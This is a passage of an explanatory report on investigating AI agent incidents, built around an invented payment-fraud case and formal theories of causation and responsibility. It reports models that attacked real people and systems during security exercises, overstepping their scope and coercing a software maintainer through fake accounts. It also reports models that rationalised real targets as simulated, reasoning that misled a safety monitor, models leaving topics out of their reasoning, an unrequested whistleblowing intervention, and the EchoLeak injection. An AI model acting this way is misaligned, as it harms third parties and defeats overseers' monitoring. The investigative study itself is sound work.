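The belief in a simulation counts as a cause of the upload under Halpern's definition, which requires only that some alternative value of the variable would have prevented the outcome. Certainty that the internet was real would have prevented it, but merely thinking that the internet might be real would not, because the model carried on in that state at the same rate as before. Anyone who writes that the model attacked "because it thought it was in a simulation" should therefore specify which alternative belief they mean, since most readers will assume that serious doubt would have been enough to stop it. This conclusion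 also assumes that the edits worked by changing what the model believed. A network tool would not normally print that a host is "not a range replica", so the model may have read the line as a warning from the organisers.

A message's position matters as well as its wording. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder came last in the input, 55% when one further step separated it from the decision, 45% with two steps, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also shaped how the model read new evidence. In the payment case, investigators would need the input in its original order as well as evidence that the agent had been told to verify new accounts, because an instruction forty steps back may have had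 little effect on the decision.

### Stated reasons that passed the test

Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it had reached a real company with real users. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and the company was reachable from the exercise's network. Anthropic tested this explanation with three edits.

| Edit to the input | Only read pages or data | Changed data, bypassed logins or scanned |
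|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

These results fit the model's own account. It already treated the company as real, so further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. However, the model had hardly examined whether it had permission. It stated that it was authorised in 75% of its answers, and withdrew the claim every time Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation.

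The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. In July, Anthropic noted that this was its newest model and that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better. In September, it replayed the run from that point for up to ten steps at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten steps gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred steps. If the decisions were closely correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The original run, though it shows what the model did on that occasion, is therefore poor evidence of how it tends to behave.

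Anthropic then wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning itself. When it wrote that the environment was real, the model stopped every time. When it wrote that the environment was simulated, the model never stopped, and after a neutral opening the model stopped in 14% of replays. So written reasoning can affect what the model does, at least when someone else writes the opening. This does not show that the reasoning a model writes unprompted includes everything that affects its actions.

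### A second investigation of the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. In this case, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI was more cautious about motive than Anthropic had been in July. The institute was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

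In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compacted the run just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four added, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

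This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line stopped the upload. The position of the text may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, while AISI's edits were in a summary from which the model continued working for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's scope reminder had lost more than half its effect within three steps.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended on the wording of the question, and three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

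The researchers also examined whether the models' arguments were sound. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to AI coding tools. A human programmer who used such tools would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models were merely confused, we would expect some errors in the other direction, although a model that seldom concluded the maintainer was real also had fewer chances to argue for it badly.

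Arguments like these can mislead whoever reads them. Anthropic checked the record of the Mythos 5 incident with one of its monitors, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour in recorded runs. The monitor flagged about 1% of the steps, because the reasoning trace led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the incident with the internal research model, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not written about the harm it had done. Investigators might do well to judge the actions without the reasoning first, then judge them again after reading it.

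### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model represents internally, which could reveal a belief that the model does not write down. To produce each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in a paragraph of text, and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

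In 234 steps of the Mythos 5 run, the reasoning trace described the environment as simulated. In 44 of these steps (19%), the NLA description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, when the trace mentioned a simulated checkout page, the NLA description mentioned a real one. The template lens detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

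Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves, and NLAs are known to produce false details. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same tool indicates "real" when a system is in fact simulated. Descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" also have a harmless explanation. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and the tool may just have described that argument. In the internal research model, Anthropic found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. It found none in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, but those answers contained no argument for continuing that the tool could have described.

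Companies don't need to save activations during a run, because anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the exact input can recompute the activations. For most commercial models, only the developer has the weights.

### Limits of the edited replays

Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its experiments. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs, which may have been less convincing than the real internet. Language models also graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every grade. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. The percentages vary even for replays from the same step. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays from step 67 in one test and went ahead in about 77% in another, presumably because the two tests counted different things.

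The replays also left the earlier part of the run unchanged, so a model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing what it had already begun. This matters less for establishing actual causation, since the but-for test holds the past fixed, than for learning how the model behaves in general. To study general behaviour, Anthropic built complete simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, a later version. In all the harmful runs, the models correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, which makes the result hard to apply to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment, because in the July incident the model also described real people as fake.

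None of these experiments explains why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, and Anthropic found no single root cause when it searched the model's training data. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the training does not seem to have rewarded them directly. Anthropic's choice of training tasks probably contributed. Some early tasks rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible. Anthropic left these tasks out when training the version it released, which employees had found more usable, and now considers omitting them a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

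### When several motives work together

A model's stated reasons can be misleading even when it has nothing to excuse. In a model forensics study on the Alignment Forum (2026), Aditya and Gerson asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company in Myanmar. One of the company's files showed that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

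The model cited many motives in its justifications, and ethics was not the most frequent. Yet removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single edit, cutting the whistleblowing rate from 65% to 35%. Edits aimed at legal concerns or investor protection each lowered the rate by about 10 percentage points. Investigators who ranked the motives by how often the trace cited them would therefore have reached a different ranking. Applying Tian and Pearl's formula to the 65% and 35% rates gives a probability between 0.46 and 1 that the ethical content was necessary in a given whistleblowing run.

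The rate fell close to zero, to about 3%, only when Aditya and Gerson removed several motives together. One motive could substitute for another, as the two payment agents could, so testing each motive alone understates its effect. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed other motives. The recipient also made a difference, with the model disclosing the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, but only 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model with purely ethical motives would presumably have warned a regulator more readily, so this model seems to have been concerned partly with who stood to lose money.

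The main difficulty with this method is knowing what an edit has changed. Deleting a passage about surveillance removes both a moral consideration and a reason for investors to fear a scandal. Aditya and Gerson therefore look for agreement between methods with different weaknesses, and find that even this works best when one factor is decisive. In another of their cases, DeepSeek R1 gave deceptive answers because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. This resembles the momentum in the Mythos 5 run, and an investigator who had only the final answer and the model's stated reasons could easily have missed it.

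### Are reasoning traces becoming less reliable?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described reasoning traces as promising but imperfect evidence of a model's intentions, and warned that this evidence might be fragile. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

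One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If this ability grows as models improve, later models may need to write down even less. Deciding whether to telephone a supplier takes a person far less than 40 minutes, so a current model could probably make that decision without writing down any of the reasoning behind it.

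Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. Training on the reasoning trace might also teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic avoids such training for this reason, but disclosed that it had done it by accident in a fraction of training runs. An investigator who relies on a trace should check whether the model was trained this way.

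### Records for a claim about motive

The reasoning trace has to be the original text of each step. Some providers give customers only a summary, which could easily have omitted the most informative moment in the Mythos 5 run. At step 81 the model wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups. At step 82 it considered that uploading to the real registry would be an attack, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. A one-line summary of the two steps might include only the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

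Investigators also need the exact input to each decision, in order, and a record of every point where the scaffold replaced earlier text with a summary, including both the summary and the original text. Otherwise, when a model did not act on a warning, they could not tell whether the warning was near the end of the input, far back in it, or lost when the text was summarized. In the payment case, the agent might have read on Monday that the supplier "says it will confirm the account", then worked on Tuesday from a summary stating that the supplier had confirmed it. The trace would then accurately report a false belief that came from an error in the summary.

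To test whether the stated belief affected the agent's decision, investigators need to be able to run the model. They could restart the payment run just before the agent skipped verification and add a note that the supplier has not confirmed the account. They should test one note that states this as fact and another that only raises doubt, placing each immediately before the decision in some runs and several steps earlier in others. If the agent skips verification about as often as it does without the note, its stated reason probably made little difference. If the developer has withdrawn the model, investigators can still report what it wrote and whether its input supported that, but they can't establish that it acted for the stated reason.

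## How can a fault in the model be told apart from a fault in a tool, a setting or a policy?

Suppose investigators have shown that the agent in the payment case skipped verification because it falsely believed the supplier had already confirmed the new account. The model may not be at fault. The mail tool may have cut off the end of the supplier's message, or the scaffold may have dropped a word when it summarised earlier steps. Even if the model misread a complete message, a working account check would have stopped the payment. Investigators can separate these possibilities by replacing one component at a time and seeing whether the failure persists.

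### Replacing one component

Each replacement requires the component as it was in the failed run, the version that replaces it, and a record of everything that stays the same.

| Component | Replacement in the payment case | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The previous model version reads the same input | Identifiers of both versions, sampling settings, and the full input, including the system prompt and tool descriptions |
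| Tool response | The mail tool returns the supplier's whole message | The tool's version, its raw response, what the scaffold passed on, and the state of the tool's data before and after the call |
| Setting | The account check runs with its list switched on | The configuration at the time of the payment, and every earlier change to it |
| Permissions | The agent has no right to pay new accounts | What the agent was able to do, and how it got that access |
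| Policy check | The check examines the recorded request again | The check's code and rules, the input it received, and its decision |

Investigators can easily overlook the state of a tool's data. If an employee corrects the supplier's database entry after the loss, a repeated lookup will return the right account number. Investigators might then conclude that the model had failed to use it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this kind of comparison differential testing, and advises ruling out the environment and the test itself before faulting the agent. Studies cited by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* support this order. In some, errors in tool use accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and in others, adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. Someone who saw only the final scores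 would have attributed those failures to the model.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) applies the method to the three stages of an agent's memory, which are writing notes, retrieving them and using them. In the first test, the agent handles all three stages. The second test keeps the agent's notes but replaces retrieval with an "oracle", a substitute that always finds the right entry. The third replaces the writing as well. Errors that disappear in the second test point to retrieval, and errors that disappear only in the third point to writing. If the agent still fails in the third test, it had the information it needed, so the fault lies in how the model uses information. The oracle returns the right answer along with competing ones and doesn't mark which is right. In the payment case, investigators could similarly give the agent both account numbers, each with its source, and see which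 one it pays.

Investigators can also test a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds everything before the decision fixed and edits only what the model sees. It sorts information failures by whether the necessary information was missing, degraded, buried or polluted. For example, the supplier's statement that it had not yet confirmed the account might have been absent from the input (missing), distorted by a summary (degraded), forty steps back (buried) or next to a forged message that contradicted it (polluted). Each kind has a different remedy, and investigators need the exact input to tell them apart. The test shows whether the model would have decided better, but not whether the loss would have been avoided, because it doesn't follow the later steps.

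Replacing the model is the hardest swap to interpret. If a more cautious model would have called the supplier, the choice of model made a difference, but the original model was not necessarily faulty. Similarly, a driver is not at fault merely because a racing driver would have avoided the crash. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a fault in the model's reasoning as a wrong decision made from adequate evidence. Investigators therefore have to establish that the input was adequate and then compare the decision with the agent's instructions.

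Those instructions may come from several places. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the task, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of the input, which can make it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. The parts can also conflict. In one of their examples, instructions to abstain from answering clashed with the scaffold's prompts and reduced accuracy. Similarly, a company's instructions might require a payment agent to ask when in doubt, while the scaffold's prompts require it to finish without asking. The record should show where each part came from, because an agent that obeyed one of two conflicting instructions may have done nothing wrong.

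### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Investigators need to suspect a component before they can test it. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework of three kinds of factor for identifying which components to suspect.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Possible example in the payment case | Records that bear mainly on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | The scaffold has no check attached to one payment function | System prompts, scaffold logs, system documentation and change logs |
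| Contextual | The task, the tools and the available information | The forged email, or a mail tool that shortens messages | User requests, outside information, and the tools' versions, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive error | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent reads "will confirm" as "has confirmed" | Reasoning traces, and the model's responses and actions |

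Reasoning traces and the model's responses also help with the other two kinds of factor, as do timestamps, runtime settings and access to the system itself. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

A single failure can involve all three kinds of cause. System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm, so the forged email and the agent's misreading of it can both be causes. The framework links user requests and outside information only to contextual factors, which seems too narrow because this material can also be needed to establish a cognitive error. For example, an investigator can't establish that an agent overlooked a warning without having the warning.

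The framework also has no obvious category for the administrator who switched off the account list. HFACS, an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite, has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Investigators of a payment agent would probably need to add both levels.

The public advisories on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, gave enough detail to identify possible causes of all three kinds but not to test them. The design of Copilot's scaffold is not public, and little is known about which emails would have triggered the leak. With the affected version, investigators could have sent the malicious email straight to the model, first with the hidden commands clearly labelled as part of an email and then without the label. If the model refused the commands only when they were labelled, it had probably failed to tell them from the user's requests.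 If it complied both times, labelling the source would not have been enough to protect users.

The same gap makes the repair hard to assess. If Microsoft changed only the input filter, a differently worded email might still get past it, and the model would be as likely as before to follow the email's instructions. If Microsoft also changed the model, the remaining risk would be smaller. The change history that Ezell and colleagues asked for would show what Microsoft changed.

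Companies can also lose the records before anyone notices a failure. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. If a supplier took six weeks to complain about an unpaid invoice, records kept for 30 days would already be gone.

### Faults that arise only in combination

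Replacing one component at a time can mislead when two components fail together. Suppose the company upgraded the agent's model on Monday, and on Tuesday the mail tool began shortening long messages. The table shows invented loss rates for two situations.

| Model | Mail tool | Losses if both changes are needed | Losses if either change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2% | 2% |
| New | Old | 3% | 60% |
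| Old | New | 4% | 60% |
| New | New (the failed run) | 60% | 60% |

If both changes are needed to cause the losses, perhaps because only the old model opened the full text of shortened messages, restoring either component almost eliminates them. An investigator who stops after restoring one component will therefore blame that component alone. If either change is enough to cause the losses, restoring only one component makes no difference, so both appear faultless. Only the first row, in which both components are restored, shows that the changes are at fault.

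The second pattern also arises when safeguards vote. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) describes a user who asks three "notaries" whether a server's cryptographic key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. An attacker sends a false key, and all three notaries vouch for it. If any one of them had been honest, the other two would still have outvoted it. Under the paper's definition, each pair of notaries is an independent cause of the break-in. The third notary is only a "progress enabler", because the user needed an answer from it to continue but the content of that answer made no difference. A company with three fraud detectors that vote on each payment should therefore record each vote as well as the result.

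Developers have met this problem in training too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have caused the flattery, which tests of each change alone had not revealed.

Testing every combination of five components with two versions each would mean 32 combinations, or 3,200 replays at 100 per combination. Shah's estimator averages a step's effect over different combinations of changes to the other steps, which is also one way to assign numerical shares to the steps. A dated change log can reduce the number of combinations to test first. If the agent handled a similar email correctly last week and only two components have changed since, testing the four combinations of their old and new versions covers the most obvious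 possible causes. The log must include components run by outside suppliers, because a company may not otherwise know that its mail tool has changed.

### Faults that made no difference

Investigators who compare the logs with the rules may find several violations, some of which had nothing to do with the loss. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a plane that goes into a dive. The cause of the dive is a part that the maintenance staff should have replaced, not his drinking or drug use. In the notary example, the user follows the protocol exactly but is still part of the cause, because the attacker needed the password that the user sent.

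*Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* notes that legal liability requires evidence of both a fault and its causal link to the damage, and that the link is especially hard to establish when there are several faults. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of 150 agent runs which found that failures of verification "appear frequently even in successful runs". An investigator who finds that an agent skipped a check has therefore found only a possible cause, and still has to test whether the check would have changed the outcome.

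Errors can also spread from one component to others. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) analyses a web service in which the user database fails, the login service reports an error, the profile service times out and the user sees an error page. Four components are abnormal, but the formal analysis identifies the database fault as the minimal cause. The analysis can treat the two halves of the system separately because everything observable that passes between them goes through one logger. Companies whose agents use tools from several suppliers could record traffic at the same kind of boundary.

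Gössler and Le Métayer developed a method for this problem in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*. They start from the record of a single failed run and ask what would have happened if a given component had followed its specification. Because the specification defines correct behavior, investigators don't have to choose a rival product as the replacement.

Correcting one component's log without adjusting the others can produce an impossible history. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) gives an example in which three processes take turns using a resource. The second process should wait until at least time 3, but it takes the resource at time 2 and collides with the first. The third also takes it too early, at time 6 instead of 7, but no other process is using it by then, so only the second process's mistake causes a collision.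 If investigators correct only the second process's log, that log shows the process taking the resource at time 3, while the resource's own log still shows it being taken at time 2.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei therefore keep only the part of each log that the fault could not have affected, and work out how the components could have continued correctly from there. In the payment case, if the agent had queried the account instead of requesting payment, the approver would never have seen the request. Investigators would therefore discard the recorded approval but keep the supplier's earlier messages. To decide what to keep, they need to know which component's output each event depended on.

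This method works only if the harm can't occur without some component violating its specification. Few companies could claim this for an AI agent. Suppose the written rules told the agent to use the account in a supplier's latest message and allowed the check to be off during updates. The company could then have lost the money even though every component followed its rules, and the fault would lie in the policy. Investigators could test this by rewriting the rule and replaying the run with the new version. A model also has no specification as exact as that of a timed process, so the company's written instructions have to serve as one.

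Suppliers often refuse to disclose how their components work. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), an earlier version of the paper by Datta and colleagues, criticises methods that treat components as black boxes, because these methods can't construct histories in which a faulty component interacts with the others differently from how it did in the log. Investigators who can run the component can avoid this limit, even if they can't read its code.

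### Checks that did not run

When a check blocks a payment, the log normally contains an entry. When a check doesn't run, there may be no entry at all. In the payment model, P is 1 whenever the check lets the request through, but this can happen in several ways:

- The check ran and found the account on an outdated list.
- The check ran without a list because someone had switched it off.
- The check crashed, and the scaffold was set to allow payments after a crash.
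- Nobody had attached the check to this payment function.

These point respectively to the data, a setting, the scaffold's error handling and its design. An investigator can tell them apart only if the scaffold records every check that should apply to a request, including any that did not run and why.

Even then, investigators face the problem of the unwatered flowers, which is that the but-for test counts too many things as causes. The loss would not have happened if the administrator had left the list on, if any of forty colleagues had switched it back on, or if the bank's chief executive had telephoned. In a similar example from Halpern, any of 100 doctors at a hospital could have treated a patient, but only one was assigned to him, and that doctor forgot.

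Halpern's solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are, with higher numbers for less normal ones. A situation in which the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1. What happened, with one doctor assigned and nobody treating Billy, has rank 2. A situation in which an unassigned doctor treats him has rank 3, because doctors don't typically treat patients assigned to someone else. An event counts as a cause only if the imagined situation used to show this is at least as normal as what happened. The assigned doctor's omission meets this condition because rank 1 is more normal than rank 2, but the other 99 doctors' omissions don't because rank 3 is less normal.

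Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, allow some situations to be impossible to compare. They add one condition to AC2, the clause of the definition that contains the counterfactual test:

s(X = x′, W = w, u) ⪰ s(u)

Here s(u) is the actual situation, the left side is the situation after the intervention, and ⪰ means "at least as normal as". They also rank each cause by how normal its best witness is, so one event can be more of a cause than another.

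"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Halpern and Hitchcock include company policies among the norms. They cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser on a university department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving the receptionist without one to write down a message. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's average agreement was 2.2 with the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 with the same claim about the assistant, although the receptionist could have taken the message if either had left a pen. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found a smaller difference. When they changed the rules so that both could take pens, people agreed slightly more with the claim about the assistant than with the one about the professor.

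Many philosophers think this kind of selection is a mistake. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective, but that judgements of actual causation are meant to be selective, partly because they help people decide what to correct. Investigators can accommodate both views in an incident report by first listing all the but-for causes, then stating which norm they used to select among them.

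The norm has to be specific enough that we can tell whether it was broken before we know the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a rule such as "don't cause problems" is useless here, because we can't tell who broke it until we have decided who caused the problem. A policy that agents must "avoid fraudulent payments" has the same defect, which can be fixed by requiring them to check each new account against the list.

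### Who switched off the account list?

In the payment case, switching off the list was a but-for cause of the loss, regardless of the rules. Whether it also counts as a cause under Halpern and Hitchcock's stricter definition depends on the rules and habits at the time.

| What the records show | Leaving the list on would have been | Was switching it off a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator switched it off that morning without permission | More normal | Yes |
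| A written procedure required it to be off during a monthly update | Less normal | No |
| The list had been off for eleven months, though the policy required it to be on | More normal by the policy, less normal by habit | It depends on which norm prevails |

In the second case, if the procedure also required someone to telephone suppliers about new accounts while the list was off, the missing call counts as a cause. If it required no safeguard during that time, investigators should examine how the company came to adopt the procedure.

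The third case is probably common, since people often disable a noisy check and forget about it. Halpern and Hitchcock don't settle which norm should prevail, but they insist that people can defend and criticise a choice of norm on rational grounds. They give the example of a neighbour who agreed to water the flowers but was known to be unreliable. They guess that people would blame the neighbour's omission somewhat less and assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose that neighbour. A company that knew for eleven months that nobody was reviewing its settings is in a similar position to the homeowner.

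To decide between these cases, investigators need the setting's old and new values, when it was changed and who changed it. They also need the permission or work order that authorised the change, the name of the person assigned to review such settings, and the policy text in force that day, not a version the company rewrote after the loss. Without the reviewer's name, investigators have no basis for singling out any of the forty colleagues who could have switched the list back on.

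The change may have come from a routine software update or from the agent itself rather than from a person's decision. If an update restored an old configuration, the record should identify the update and who released it. If the agent had the necessary permission, it might have switched off the list to complete its task. The change would then be a step in the run rather than part of the context, and the agent's excessive permissions would be another possible cause. If the agent works through an employee's login, the log has to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, or investigators may blame the employee for a change the agent made.

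### Tracing a disposition back to training

If the swaps show that the model tends to skip verification even with complete information and clear instructions, investigators may ask how it acquired that tendency. They can't determine this from the failed run and need records that the developer made months earlier.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a change log for each model version, covering the training data, the feedback and the learning methods. Investigators could then run successive versions on the same payment case and find the first one that often skips verification. The log would show what had changed since the previous version, which narrows the search but leaves each of those changes as a possible cause.

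METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for much more after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and run classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR also wants to know whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, strengthened it. For the payment agent, that would mean searching for training tasks in which the model skipped a check and still received a high reward. The developer must have kept the tasks, the model's outputs and the rewards for this search to be possible. Finding when the behaviour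 changed would also require copies of the model saved during training.

This kind of search finds correlations. To test whether some of the data caused the tendency, METR suggests ablation, which means removing that data and studying how the resulting model behaves. This is a component swap applied to part of the training data. Like the other swaps, it can miss a cause, because two sets of tasks may each be enough to teach the same habit. It is also far more expensive, since every swap requires more training. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

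Even a successful search would find a cause many steps removed from the loss. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a chain in which someone lights a match on a ship, a cask of rum ignites, the ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. The match is a but-for cause of the death, but only because there were also rum, other flammable material, an insurance policy and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss needed only the last of these to lead to the death, so on their graded view of causation it is more of a cause than the match. A reward given during training also needed a forged email, a disabled list and an approver's consent to cost the company money. The developer still has good reason to look for it, because the tendency it reinforced may exist in every other company's copy of the model.

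## How is responsibility divided when several things contributed?

The tests described so far identify causes but do not measure how much each one contributed. In the payment case, the agent's request, the open check and the approval were all causes of the loss. If the company, the agent's supplier and an insurer have to share that loss, they will want figures for each contribution. Philosophers sometimes claim that causal contribution comes in degrees, as Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) note in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. Computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate those degrees. An incident record can supply the facts for these calculations but can't determine which calculation to use.

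### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004) introduced one such measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event became decisive, meaning that the outcome would depend on it alone.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote made the difference, but if five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result had been 6–5 to begin with, each of the winner's six voters would have had a degree of 1, and the five who voted for the loser would have had 0.

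Suppose the company in the payment case has three approvers, and a payment needs consent from at least two. If all three consent, one would have to change their vote before either of the others became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If only two consent, either could have stopped the payment by refusing, so each has a degree of 1. The table gives the degree for each approver who consented, under this rule and two others.

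| Approvers who consented | One consent needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | No payment | No payment |
| Two | 1/2 | 1 | No payment |
| Three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The record must therefore show every vote and the rule that combined them. If the rule required two consents but the log contains only the word "approved", a particular approver might have a degree of responsibility of 0, 1/2 or 1. If the log contains all three votes but the company has since changed the rule, investigators using the new rule might calculate 1/3 or 1 instead of 1/2.

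Investigators also need to know whether the votes were independent. Suppose all three approvers consented to a payment and two consents were enough, but the second approver always copies the first. If the first had refused, the second would have refused too, and the payment would have failed. The first approver's degree of responsibility is then 1, while the other two still have 1/2. To detect the copying, investigators need the time of each vote, what each approver could see of the others' votes, and enough earlier cases to establish the pattern.

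### Backups and approvers nobody asked

Chockler and Halpern based their measure on the original Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) adapts it to the modified definition. The degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed at their actual values, minimized over causes and witnesses. In the 11–0 election, any six votes form a cause and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each voter's degree is again 1/6.

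The two versions can give different degrees of responsibility when there is a backup. In the batch agent case, the invoice agent's request is a cause only if we hold fixed the fact that the batch agent's payment failed. Under the modified definition, we count both the request, which we change, and the failed payment, which we hold fixed, so the request has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern count only variables that we change from their actual values, so the failed payment isn't counted and the request has a degree of 1.

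However, they also consider excluding unreasonable situations. Here, we have to imagine that the bank rejected a payment as a duplicate although there was no earlier payment. If we exclude that situation, we have to imagine instead that the batch agent made no request. That is one change, so the other request's degree falls to 1/2. The batch agent's request has a degree of 0 in every version, provided that the record shows how the bank handled the two payments. Without that information, both requests have a degree of 1/2.

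Dividing responsibility may require knowing what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Alechina and colleagues describe roadworks in which one contractor fails to do a preparatory task and later fails to surface the road. A second contractor was supposed to lay cables between those two tasks but never got the chance. The second contractor's degree of responsibility for the unfinished road is 0 if it would have turned up and 1/3 if it would have stayed away.

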